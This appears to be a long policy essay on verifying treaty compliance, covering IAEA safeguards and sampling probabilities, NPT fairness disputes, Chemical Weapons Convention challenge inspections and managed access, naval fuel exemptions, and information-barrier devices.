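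The scores can also be old. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* (2025) records 15 safety audits that year. At that rate, a full round would take about 13 years. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the official in charge of the audits says there is a clear need to consider time limits on old results. The same newsletter reports that audit work in 2025 identified 2,862 deficiencies and closed 985. A new group of experts is studying how the audits could give small states more practical support.

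Of the three, the Montreal Protocol makes it easiest to tell whether a signatory is in breach, because its lighter terms ended on a known date. The aviation system provides more information about how well each state is doing. The Paris rules require the least from weak states and leave the most doubt about states that don't report. The Montreal approach is also the most expensive for richer members, and it suits a task with an end point, such as phasing out a chemical, better than a continuing one, such as inspecting airlines.

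### The complaint against the Non-Proliferation Treaty

India regards the NPT as discriminatory because it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. In 1998, Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that December, called this "nuclear apartheid". Many NPT members complain that they must accept full safeguards while the five make only voluntary offers, and that the promise to negotiate towards disarmament has no deadline. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board go to states with advanced nuclear technology. Some of the states with the lightest checks therefore help to judge whether other states comply.

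The treaty's defenders answer that it was a bargain. States without nuclear weapons got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to disarmament, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Most of that decline came from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which expired in February 2026. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the five are keeping their side of the bargain.

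A more convincing reply is that states without nuclear weapons gain from each other's restraint, whatever the five do. Argentina and Brazil, for example, are each safer if inspectors can confirm that the other has no bomb. Defenders also doubt that the five would have joined a treaty that required them to disarm at once.

The more recent Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, supports that doubt. It bans the weapons for all its members. More than 70 states have joined, but none of the nine states that have nuclear weapons has. This resembles the example in which nine small states accept the strict rule and the large one refuses.

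The NPT is still unfair, and resentment of its unequal terms has left the IAEA with less access in Brazil and Egypt. Brazil has said that it will not accept further restrictions, including an additional protocol, until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. Egypt has also refused an additional protocol, because Israel remains outside the NPT. Both governments may have other motives, but the unequal terms give them an argument that many other states find reasonable.

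### One norm with graded proof

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise. Every signatory accepts the same ban, and only the required proof of compliance varies. This avoids the main grievance against the NPT, which is that some signatories may do what others may not. Mistakes in setting the tiers are also less serious, because the ban still applies below every threshold.

The usual objection is that weaker proof leads to a weaker norm, as happened when the Soviet Union ignored the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections. Harstad's analysis of compliance helps explain why. If members comply only to keep the others' cooperation, the agreement can require less of them when the others are less likely to notice a breach.

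Suppose a government would gain 10 from cheating and lose 40 if caught. If it considers nothing else, it will comply only when the chance of being caught is above one in four. If light checks catch cheating 5 per cent of the time, its expected loss is only 2, so it cheats. A government that would also lose 40 but could gain only 1 would comply under the same checks. Light checks are therefore fairly safe for a signatory that could do little with a breach. They are much riskier for one that gets them because it is powerful or secretive, since it may have a lot to gain. Many governments comply for better reasons than fear of being caught, but verification has to deter those that don't.

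Drafters may not need to weaken the checks to win members. In the environmental treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied, specific obligations put states off, but monitoring provisions made no clear difference. Inspections of weapons sites are far more intrusive than most environmental monitoring, so the finding may not apply there. Still, drafters should at least ask whether a reluctant state objects to the checks or to the rule itself.

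Graded proof also needs a way for the checker to demand more when something looks wrong. Under the revised small quantities protocol, the IAEA can carry out special inspections even in a state that normally has no routine ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. A right that governments are reluctant to use adds less assurance than the treaty text suggests. Letting the checker act on its own evidence, without waiting for one government to accuse another, would be safer.

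Under California's AI law, only large developers have to publish an assessment of the danger, so the duty itself depends on size. If the duty were the same for everyone and only the required proof varied, a small company with a dangerous model would have to make the same assessment as a large one. It could keep the cost down by using a shared public test and a short form, and the state could ask for more proof if the result was worrying.

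## Deciding how much checking each signatory gets

If every signatory accepts the same ban and only the proof varies, someone has to decide how much proof each one must provide. For nuclear material, the IAEA decides. It carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). For decades it based its checks on the facility, so two reactors of the same type got the same inspections in any country. It now plans checks for each state as a whole, starting with the ways that state could obtain material for a bomb.

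### The same criteria at every facility

The older approach dates from 1959, when the IAEA wrote its first inspection procedures, which covered a single research reactor in Japan (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). The agency later had written criteria that specified what inspectors should check, how often and how thoroughly, for each type of facility and the nuclear material in it.

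Inspectors had two goals at each facility. To meet the quantity goal, they had to check enough over an accounting period, usually a year, to conclude that nobody had removed a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. To meet the timeliness goal, they had to check often enough to notice a sudden removal.

The IAEA could then count how often it met its own goals. In 2000 it fully met the quantity goal at 158 of 182 power reactors but at only six of nine enrichment plants, according to *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the American think tank FDD. A missed goal meant that inspectors had done less than planned, not that material had disappeared.

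### How many items to check

Inspectors seldom measure everything at a facility. A store might hold 100 containers that the operator has listed as full of enriched uranium, and the inspectors test a random selection. Suppose the list has *N* items, the operator has falsified *d* of them, and the inspectors check *n*. The chance that they pick at least one false item is:

1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

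C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that miss every false item.

If five of 100 containers are false, checking 20 gives about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. Checking 45 raises the chance to about 95 per cent, so the extra 25 checks add less than the first 20 did. If one of ten containers is false, inspectors have to check nine to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

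Now suppose that the ten containers are all the nuclear material in one country and the 100 are all of it in another. An inspectorate could treat the two countries equally in at least three ways:

| Rule | Country with 10 items, 1 false | Country with 100 items, 5 false |
|---|---|---|
| Equal visits (nine items each) | 9 checked, 90% chance of detection | 9 checked, 38% chance |
| Equal shares (a fifth of the items) | 2 checked, 20% chance | 20 checked, 68% chance |
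| Equal assurance (at least 90%) | 9 checked, 90% chance | 37 checked, 91% chance |

Cheating is easier in the large country under equal visits and in the small one under equal shares. The third rule gives other governments about the same confidence in both, but the large country could complain that it gets four times as many checks, and the small one that it has to open nearly everything it owns.

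These results depend heavily on *d*, which inspectors don't know. They can estimate it from the amount of material needed for a bomb. If 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is enough and each container should hold 5 kilograms, a state would have to empty five containers. If each container held 25 kilograms, emptying one would be enough, and inspectors would have to check 90 of the 100 containers for a 90 per cent chance of finding the empty one.

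A common approximation for the sample size is *n* ≈ *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*)), where *β* is the accepted chance of missing all the false items. For the large country, accepting a 50 per cent chance of a miss instead of 10 per cent cuts the sample from 37 containers to 13. An inspectorate can therefore check far fewer containers in a country it has good reason to trust.

### What the sample leaves out

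The formula assumes that an inspector who checks a false item always recognises it. If the instruments detect only half of them, the 90 per cent chance of detection in the small country falls to 45 per cent. The formula also assumes that inspectors can reach every item, and that the operator can't predict which ones they will check or swap containers during the visit. It covers only one visit, so a state that removes material the next day may have until the following inspection to use it.

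The most serious omission is that *N* counts only listed items. Inspectors who check all 100 containers still have no chance of finding another in a building the state never declared.

A government that wants a bomb can also choose its route. If it would face a 95 per cent chance of detection at the declared store and a 10 per cent chance at a secret plant, it will probably choose the secret plant. Doubling the checks at the store would then leave the chance of detection at 10 per cent.

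Iraq exposed this weakness by hiding a weapons programme in the 1980s while it was under safeguards. *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, 2014) lists Egypt, Iran, North Korea, South Korea and Syria as other states whose undisclosed activities have challenged the agency since the 1990s. These activities ranged from weapons programmes to laboratory experiments, but all of these states had to declare their nuclear activities at the time.

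The IAEA also had a budget problem, because nuclear power was growing but governments did not want to pay for more routine inspections. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) records that the amount of nuclear material under safeguards had grown by 14 per cent in five years, and that the agency had added 136 facilities and other locations.

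In 1997 the Board approved the additional protocol. A state that accepts it has to tell the IAEA about its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and let inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. In return, as Hibbs explains, governments and the agency agreed in principle that transparent states should get fewer routine inspections.

The IAEA began writing a separate plan for each state that qualified, though at first it still based inspections at declared plants mainly on the old criteria. In its report for 2004 it introduced the "state-level concept", which meant considering a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. By the end of 2019 it had plans for 132 states, according to *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper by Bytchkov and Cooley from a dialogue between Russian and American experts.

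### Mapping the routes to a bomb

These plans, called state-level approaches, start from an acquisition path analysis. An acquisition path is a series of steps by which a state could obtain nuclear material usable in a weapon. For example, a state might take low-enriched fuel from a declared store and enrich it further in a secret plant. It might instead put undeclared uranium into a declared reactor and then separate the plutonium. The IAEA described its refined procedure in 2025:

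1. Analysts map the technically possible paths, including those that use declared plants, secret ones or both.
2. They estimate how long the state would need to complete each path. A path is "near term" if it takes two years or less, "medium term" if it takes two to five, and "long term" if it takes five or more.
3. They set a detection goal for each path. The goal is higher for short paths, and for those involving separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them.
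4. They give each step on a path a performance target, so that the targets together meet the goal for the path.
5. They choose measures that the state's agreements allow, such as inspections, cameras or analysis of satellite images, and decide how often and how intensively to use them. One inspection can serve several targets.

Suppose one country has a working enrichment plant, a second has a power reactor but no way to separate plutonium, and a third has only a little uranium in hospital equipment. The first might be able to misuse its plant within months. The second might need three years to build a secret separation plant, and the third ten years to build everything it would need. The same procedure would give the first country frequent inspections at its enrichment plant and the third very few inspections.

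Bytchkov and Cooley warned that the results of the second step depended heavily on how the analysts assigned to each state judged what it could build and how fast. The IAEA therefore developed a model secret plant with standard times for processing one bomb's worth of material. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, Brazil and the United States, helped develop it. Analysts still have to judge whether a country has the industry and knowledge to build such a plant.

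Inspectors can't take a random sample from sites they don't know about. To cover the secret steps of a path, the agency looks for inconsistencies between a state's reports, other countries' trade records, satellite images and what inspectors find. It can then ask to visit a suspicious location. Xinhua reports that the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, but those mainly protect material inspectors already know about.

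### Fewer inspections for most states

By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the refined method to write or update its approaches for 45 states, up from 30 at the end of 2023. All 45 already had the broader conclusion, the agency's strongest annual finding. The agency was still adapting the method for states without that conclusion, and had put off deciding how to apply it to the nuclear-weapon states and to India, Israel and Pakistan.

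For almost all of the 45 states, the expected average number of field visits a year stayed the same or fell. In a few it rose slightly. The IAEA gave no figures for individual countries, and it had designed the change to fit its existing budget. The result therefore shows that the agency could apply its new goals mostly by shifting effort within a state, but it doesn't show that the earlier number of inspections was too high.

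Older figures also suggest that facilities were gradually inspected less often. According to FDD's tables, states with the broader conclusion and the reduced inspection schemes that go with it received 1,330 inspections in 2010 and 1,328 in 2015. But the number of safeguarded facilities in those states rose from 470 to 535, so inspections per facility fell from about 2.8 to 2.5. Some of the fall may come from changes in which states belonged to the group.

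### The broader conclusion

To draw the broader conclusion, the IAEA needs to be confident that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Measuring the declared material helps show that the declarations are correct. Showing that they are complete requires evidence about places and activities the state may have left out, which the agency can't get in enough depth without an additional protocol. The IAEA reported that, for 2024, 31 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol, and that it could vouch only for the declared material in those states.

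An additional protocol makes the conclusion possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the 2025 results that the European Union cites, 63 states with both agreements had not yet received the conclusion. Seventy-five states had received it, only six more than Bytchkov and Cooley counted at the end of 2019.

Many of the pending states are small. In 2019, 43 of the 62 pending states had small quantities protocols. Cooley and Moran explain in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* that some states lacked the conclusion because the IAEA had found deficiencies in important areas of cooperation. They add that a state may cooperate poorly because it lacks legal authority, money or technical skill. A state can also go without the conclusion for reasons outside its control, as Ukraine did again for 2025.

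The conclusion affects how closely the IAEA inspects a state. Cooley and Moran give the example of spent fuel at a power station. In a state with the broader conclusion, the agency might accept a lower chance of detecting the fuel's removal, or take longer to detect it. This is reasonable because a state would need a separation plant to get plutonium out of the fuel, and the agency has looked for one and found no signs of it.

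Reducing checks is risky because, if the agency has missed a secret separation plant, it will also have reduced its checks on the fuel that the plant needs. Reviewing the conclusion every year limits this risk only if a review can find what earlier ones missed. The conclusion rests on finding no sign of undeclared activity, and the IAEA acknowledges that it can't give absolute assurance.

### Different treatment and discrimination

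The IAEA argues that its method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". It bases its goals for each state on the state's technical capabilities, the type of safeguards agreement it has, and the conclusion the agency has drawn about it. The claim holds only if these factors are relevant to the risk and states that match on all of them get the same treatment.

The first condition mostly holds. A country that can enrich uranium is closer to a bomb than one that can't, whatever its intentions, so it needs more checks to provide the same assurance. The type of agreement is harder to defend as a measure of risk, because it is partly a historical privilege. In its 2014 document, the agency promises consistent treatment only among states with the same type of agreement, which leaves the lighter checks on nuclear-weapon states in place.

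Outsiders can test the second condition only roughly. In FDD's figures for 2015, power reactors got about 2.7 inspections each in states with the broader conclusion and reduced inspection schemes, and about 2.5 in states without an additional protocol. Enrichment plants got about 16 each in the first group and 23 in the second. The type of plant seems to have mattered far more than the type of state. Iran, which had accepted extra monitoring under an interim nuclear deal, probably accounts for much of the gap in the enrichment figures. But averages could hide unfair treatment of a particular country.

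The refined method should make such treatment less likely. The IAEA reports that the method's results are consistent and reproducible, and several levels of managers review each approach before the head of safeguards approves it. Two teams that use the same standard times should reach similar answers. But they could still share a mistaken assumption about a country, and the agency is assessing its own work. Bytchkov and Cooley note that nobody had independently assessed the approaches, and that the IAEA keeps them secret even from the states they cover.

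### Russia's objection

When the agency presented the state-level concept to its Board in 2013, it got what Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, calls a "vitriolic response". Russia led the criticism, and other governments had questions.

Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, gives the Russian case in detail. Under the old criteria, he argues, the type of plant and material determined the checks, so politics had little room to influence them. Under the new concept, the secretariat (the IAEA's permanent staff) decides how much checking each state gets, and governments have to trust its judgement. He objects in particular to the six "state-specific factors" that it considers:

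- the state's safeguards agreement and the conclusion drawn about it
- its nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the abilities of its own nuclear accounting system
- whether the IAEA can use certain measures there, such as unannounced inspections
- how well the state cooperates
- the agency's past experience in the state

Berdennikov calls the last two subjective because they depend on the secretariat's opinion, and says "related technical capabilities" is so vague that it could include almost anything. Cooley and Moran partly support him. They looked for ways to score the factors numerically and concluded that the general characteristics could not be "meaningfully quantified". However, they found that some components could have performance indicators, such as whether reports arrive on time.

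The cooperation factor also affects signatories that can't report well. According to Cooley and Moran, poor cooperation doesn't change a state's possible paths to a bomb or the priority of detecting them. But the IAEA may need more visits to reach the same confidence, so a poorly staffed government could face more inspections than a capable one with the same material. The extra inspections are easier to justify because the agency is supposed to offer help first, usually training.

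Russia's other main complaint concerns information from third parties, including foreign intelligence services. Berdennikov wants the IAEA to disclose the origin of any information it did not collect through its own inspections, and to defend that information openly before the Board. This would let a government answer a false accusation. But few intelligence services would hand over evidence on those terms, and the agency would lose some of its best leads on secret sites. Hibbs points out that Russia has itself given the IAEA such information, about South Africa in the early 1990s and Iraq in 2002.

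The secretariat replied in 2014 that the concept created no new rights or duties. It promised to use uniform processes and to keep the measurement of declared material at the core of its work. Berdennikov welcomed several of its assurances, including one that the factors would exclude political considerations. But the reply did not address part of his objection, because an agency can use its existing rights more heavily in one country than in another. The later work on standard times and performance targets addresses his objection better.

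The old system also left room for judgement on the most important question, how governments should respond to a breach. *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012) reports Moscow's resentment that South Korea escaped a finding of non-compliance after failing to report enriching uranium with a laser, while Iran was found non-compliant for its own unreported activities. Some Western experts agreed in principle, though many thought Iran's long record of deception made its case far worse. At the time, the IAEA still used the facility criteria as its main guide for inspections, but those criteria could not determine how governments should respond.

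Most of the people Hibbs asked in 2012 thought Russia's real quarrel was with the West. They may have been right, but two years later he described Russia's questions as good ones that the IAEA had to answer. The dispute is still unresolved. At the 2026 NPT review conference, *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* called the state-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the Board receives a full report and makes a decision. The secretariat maintains that it already has the authority it needs. In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference failed to agree on any of its five traditional resolutions, including the one on safeguards, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026).

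More openness would help, but the IAEA can't safely publish its path analyses, because a state that saw its own would learn which routes the agency watched least. The agency could more safely publish how often it meets its targets, grouped by type of plant and agreement. It used to publish similar information, but FDD found that it gave less detail for 2010 and no figures on meeting its goals for 2015. It could also let independent reviewers with suitable clearances compare its plans for similar states, without showing those plans to any government.

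## Checking signatories with legitimate secrets

The IAEA keeps its path analyses secret so that governments can't exploit them, and governments hide parts of their military and industrial sites for similar reasons. Inspectors can often work around this secrecy because they only need to answer a narrow question. If they want to know whether a factory makes nerve agent, they don't need the formula for the radar-absorbing paint it also makes for the air force. Treaty drafters have therefore tried to design inspections that would detect any nerve agent without revealing the paint formula.

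### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The US government's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the Chemical Weapons Convention's unusually detailed rules for checking members with legitimate secrets. The rules cover challenge inspections at any site, declared or not. The accusing member must identify the site, the suspected breach and the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

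The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands, but it can then play for time. This is the slowest timetable the rules allow at an undeclared site after 12 hours' notice:

| Hours after notice | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors arrive at the point of entry |
| 24 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
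| 48 | Inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits |
| 120 | The state gives access inside |
| 204 | Inspectors finish, unless the state agrees to an extension |

The accuser draws the requested perimeter at least 10 metres outside any buildings and security fences. The accused state can propose a different line, but it has to enclose the whole of the original one. This lets the state keep inspectors farther away without excluding any building the accuser included. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the accused state's line stands.

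During these talks, the inspectors can work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They film the exits, check departing lorries, and take samples of air, soil and waste water. They may not search departing people or their private cars, so someone could smuggle out a flask or a hard drive. Reactors and contaminated soil are much harder to remove in five days, so the procedure is better at finding a production plant than a small laboratory.

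Managed access begins with a briefing, at which the state can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspicion. The inspectors write a plan, and the two sides negotiate where they may go and what they may sample. The state can protect its secrets in several ways:

- It can put away papers, log off computers and shroud equipment.
- It can limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the three schedules and the products they break down into.
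- It can let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. The treaty calls this random selective access.
- In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Suppose a site has 20 similar bunkers and the state lets inspectors enter five. If one holds weapons and the inspectors don't know which, they have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. A good tip improves those odds. The state doesn't know which five the inspectors will choose, so it would have to clear out every bunker that could incriminate it.

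Limiting sample analysis to scheduled chemicals could weaken an inspection more. Chlorine isn't on any schedule, so the analysis would miss the substance at the centre of the current allegations against Sudan's army.

A state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion in another way. It might partly uncover a shrouded item, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach. The inspectors' report must describe how much access and cooperation they received, so other members can see how much the state's restrictions affected the result.

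### Managed access for nuclear inspectors

Under an additional protocol, the IAEA can ask for access without waiting for one government to accuse another. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours when its inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. It makes more than 100 such visits in a typical year, so a request is much less insulting than a challenge inspection would be.

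The model protocol allows managed access to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. A state can tell the IAEA in advance where it expects to need such limits. The limits must not prevent the agency from gaining credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. When a state can't provide access, it must try to satisfy the agency through other means, or in some cases at a nearby location. The American version also has a national security exclusion, in line with the country's voluntary offer agreement.

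Brazil reached a similar compromise under ordinary safeguards. In 2004 it refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying it wanted to protect its technology. The inspectors could measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant without knowing how a centrifuge worked, but they had to make sure no pipes diverted uranium past the measuring points. The IAEA eventually accepted screens around parts of the machines, provided inspectors could see enough of the pipes and connections to check this.

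### Keeping the inspectors' files secret

A company that lets inspectors in also has to trust them with what they learn. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the convention's Confidentiality Annex has the same legal force as its main articles. The annex requires inspectors to collect only what they need, and some plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant.

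The OPCW (2008) guidelines classify confidential information as restricted, protected or highly protected, depending on how much damage disclosure could do and how much of an advantage it could give a particular person, company or state. Officials see only what they need for their work. Other governments can still receive the annual declarations, though, so information kept from the public may still reach a rival.

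OPCW's *Opening Statement at the Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes procedures for finding the cause and effects of a leak. The commission settles disputes about confidentiality. But under the annex, the OPCW isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a company has good reason to want its secrets kept out of the files. In India, government escorts accompany the inspectors. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention instructs the escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and also to clear up doubts that arise during the inspection, which would be harder if they only protected information.

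### Nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

By July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had also never requested an investigation of alleged use, which is a separate procedure under the convention.

Sudan has since become an obvious candidate. In September 2026 *The Washington Post* described documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that the specialists the newspaper consulted found the material credible but said a definite answer would require access to sites and witnesses. Sudan denies using chemical weapons, and its own committee reported finding no evidence in the places it examined. Flatoff's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical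 Weapons Use* (2026) recounts that the American ambassador replied at the OPCW in July that such a committee was no substitute for independent verification.

Even so, governments have mostly asked questions. Mauritania's *Note Verbale* (2025) asked the Executive Council that June to help clarify the reports. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* called for a challenge inspection that October. Almost a year later, the OPCW told the Emirati newspaper The National (2026) only that several countries had formally sought clarification from Sudan. On 23 November 2026, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported that the council was still considering the matter and that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help. Sudan can answer a request for clarification without opening any site, and it has a seat on the council until May 2027.

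An OPCW (2025) statement to the council confirmed that the secretariat can't start an investigation by itself. It attributes the lack of challenge inspections partly to drafters having designed them for a different political environment, and to members having requested improvised missions instead, in countries including Syria, Britain and Ukraine. Those missions have produced useful evidence. But Britain invited the OPCW after the Salisbury poisoning, and a government suspected of a violation may not invite inspectors to investigate it.

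Other explanations concern the accuser, which has to disclose some of its intelligence and may end up helping the accused. Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that another has a weapons programme, and believes an inspection would have a 50 per cent chance of finding proof if the programme exists. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser should still be about 82 per cent sure, but the accused will call the result an acquittal. The accused or its allies could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own military sites.

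As of May 2025, 51 members hadn't designated the points where inspectors could enter, and there was no record that 107 members had provided radio frequencies. These practical obstacles can't explain why governments avoided the procedure for nearly three decades, because better paperwork would have fixed most of them.

The pattern is similar in other cases. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted in 2002 that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had never requested a challenge inspection there. FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026) reports that Washington and several allies still believe Iran has had an illicit programme. In 2018, a gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. Two years later, Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020)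 still called such an inspection "uncharted territory". When an accuser doesn't request an inspection, outsiders can't tell whether it has weak evidence, wants to protect good evidence or expects an inspection to fail.

### The American exemptions

In its 1998 law implementing the convention, the United States gave itself exemptions that the treaty doesn't contain. The law allows the President to refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security interests. It also bans sending inspectors' samples to a laboratory outside the country.

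Critics, including the chemical weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker, have argued that these exemptions weaken the treaty and encourage other countries to copy them. The objection is especially strong against the President's power to refuse a challenge inspection, because the convention gives no member that right. Managed access already lets a government protect military secrets inside a site, so a complete refusal should rarely be necessary.

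Defenders answer that a president must have the final say over access to the country's most sensitive laboratories, and that no president has had to refuse a challenge inspection. The second point is weak because nobody has requested such an inspection. On samples, they argue that a foreign laboratory could learn a company's process from traces unrelated to weapons. They can also cite the politics of ratification, since the Senate made the ban on exporting samples a condition of its approval in 1997, when the treaty passed by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than it needed.

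The sample ban makes little difference to routine inspections, because inspectors usually analyse industrial samples on site. When they do send samples away, at least two designated laboratories test them independently, according to *The verification regime's implementation by the OPCW Technical Secretariat*. For samples taken in the United States, those laboratories would have to be American, so a government that suspected the United States would have little reason to believe even accurate results.

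Concern about exposing secrets also helped defeat a proposed verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspections would expose biodefence and company secrets without catching cheats. The draft had its own managed-access rules, but the United States considered them inadequate.

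### Nuclear fuel inside a submarine

Comprehensive safeguards agreements make an exception for nuclear material in military uses other than explosives. The main example is fuel for submarine reactors. Navies closely guard the designs of these reactors because the details can reveal how fast, how quietly and for how long a submarine can travel.

A state that wants to use the exception must promise not to make weapons with the material. It must also agree with the IAEA on the period or circumstances in which normal safeguards won't apply, and keep the agency informed of the material's total amount and composition. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

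No state has yet completed such an arrangement. Brazil began formal discussions with the IAEA in 2022, and Australia asked to negotiate one in March 2023. Both were still in talks in 2025. Their plans create different problems:

| | Australia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the fuel | The United States and Britain, in sealed reactors | Its own fuel plants |
| Type of uranium | Weapons-grade | Enriched to less than 20 per cent |
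| Easier to check | Each reactor stays a single sealed item | The uranium needs more enrichment before use in a bomb |
| Harder to check | One reactor may hold enough for several bombs | The fuel passes through several plants, and Brazil can enrich uranium |

Inspectors could track Australia's reactors without looking inside, for example by confirming each one's identity on delivery and checking later that nobody had removed it. Australia has also said it won't enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and its additional protocol helps the IAEA look for secret plants that could do either. In Brazil, inspectors would have to track the uranium through more steps, and do so without an additional protocol, though a joint Argentine-Brazilian agency also inspects the country's nuclear material.

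China objects to the Australian plan because it would transfer weapons-grade uranium from nuclear-weapon states to a state without such weapons. China has a strategic interest in opposing the submarines, but other critics also worry about the precedent. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it had decided to build naval reactors in the future. A state in that position could enrich uranium well beyond what its power stations need, say the material was for submarines, and ask to take it out of normal safeguards.

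The Australian and Brazilian arrangements should specify when the exception to safeguards for naval fuel begins, how much material it covers and what inspectors can still check. If safeguards stop as soon as a state calls uranium "naval fuel", inspectors could lose track of it for years before it reaches a submarine. Keeping safeguards in place until workers load the fuel into the reactor would make that gap much smaller.

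### Devices that show only yes or no

Sometimes even limited access would reveal too much. A detailed radiation measurement can show that an object contains plutonium, but it can also reveal how a country builds its warheads. An information barrier solves this by putting a computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer compares the measurement with an agreed threshold and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Similarly, OPCW inspectors set their instruments to display only chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

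From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such devices for nuclear material in the Trilateral Initiative. The devices were meant to let the IAEA check plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in its secret shape. They tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. If the minimum was 2 kilograms and an object held 4, the inspectors would see a green light and learn only that it held more than 2.

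In 2000, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, showed Russian visitors a prototype that measured a classified weapon component behind a barrier. Russian scientists demonstrated their own system in 2009. These trials showed that a device could produce a useful result without displaying the underlying measurement. They didn't lead to regular inspections. A passing result also wouldn't have proved that the object came from a warhead, since a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass the same tests.

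Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it might secretly store or transmit the measurement, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to turn green. The host is unlikely to let anyone take the device away for examination once it has measured a secret object.

Britain and Norway worked on this problem together from 2007, using simple parts that both countries could examine. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors take a random selection home before any device measures a secret. If they take five out of ten, a single device rigged by the host has a 50 per cent chance of escaping examination, and the chance that three rigged devices all escape is 1 in 12. The method assumes that the inspectors would recognise a rigged device when they took it apart.

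In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. It compares an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Suppose the genuine warhead would add 600 counts to one radiation detector. The host secretly loads 400 counts beforehand, so a matching object brings the total to 1,000. The host preloads the other detectors so that a match brings each of them to 1,000 too, and a match therefore reveals nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake that adds only 500 counts to the first detector brings its total to 900.

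The host could load a detector with 500 counts to make a fake warhead pass. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the genuine warhead and which on the one being checked. A host that prepares one set for a fake has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in each round, and about 3 per cent over five rounds. Researchers demonstrated the basic measurement in 2016, using metal cubes in place of warheads. In a real inspection, both sides would first have to agree that the reference warhead was genuine, which no detector can establish by itself.

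### When to accept a secrecy claim

A checker has to judge a claim of secrecy without seeing the secret. The claim is acceptable if it is narrow, made in advance and paired with substitute evidence. A narrow claim covers a particular machine, document or measurement, not a whole site. The signatory should make the claim before anyone suspects a breach, because a later claim could be an invention to hide one. The substitute evidence has to address the same question as the withheld evidence, so a tour of unrelated rooms can't replace an inspection of a locked laboratory.

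| Claim | Narrow? | Made in advance? | Substitute evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's centrifuge screens | Yes | Yes, before the plant opened | Yes, pipes and uranium measurements |
| American ban on exporting samples | Fairly | Yes | Weak, because only American laboratories could test them |
| American power to refuse inspections | No, it covers any facility | The power is, but not the places it will protect | The law requires none |
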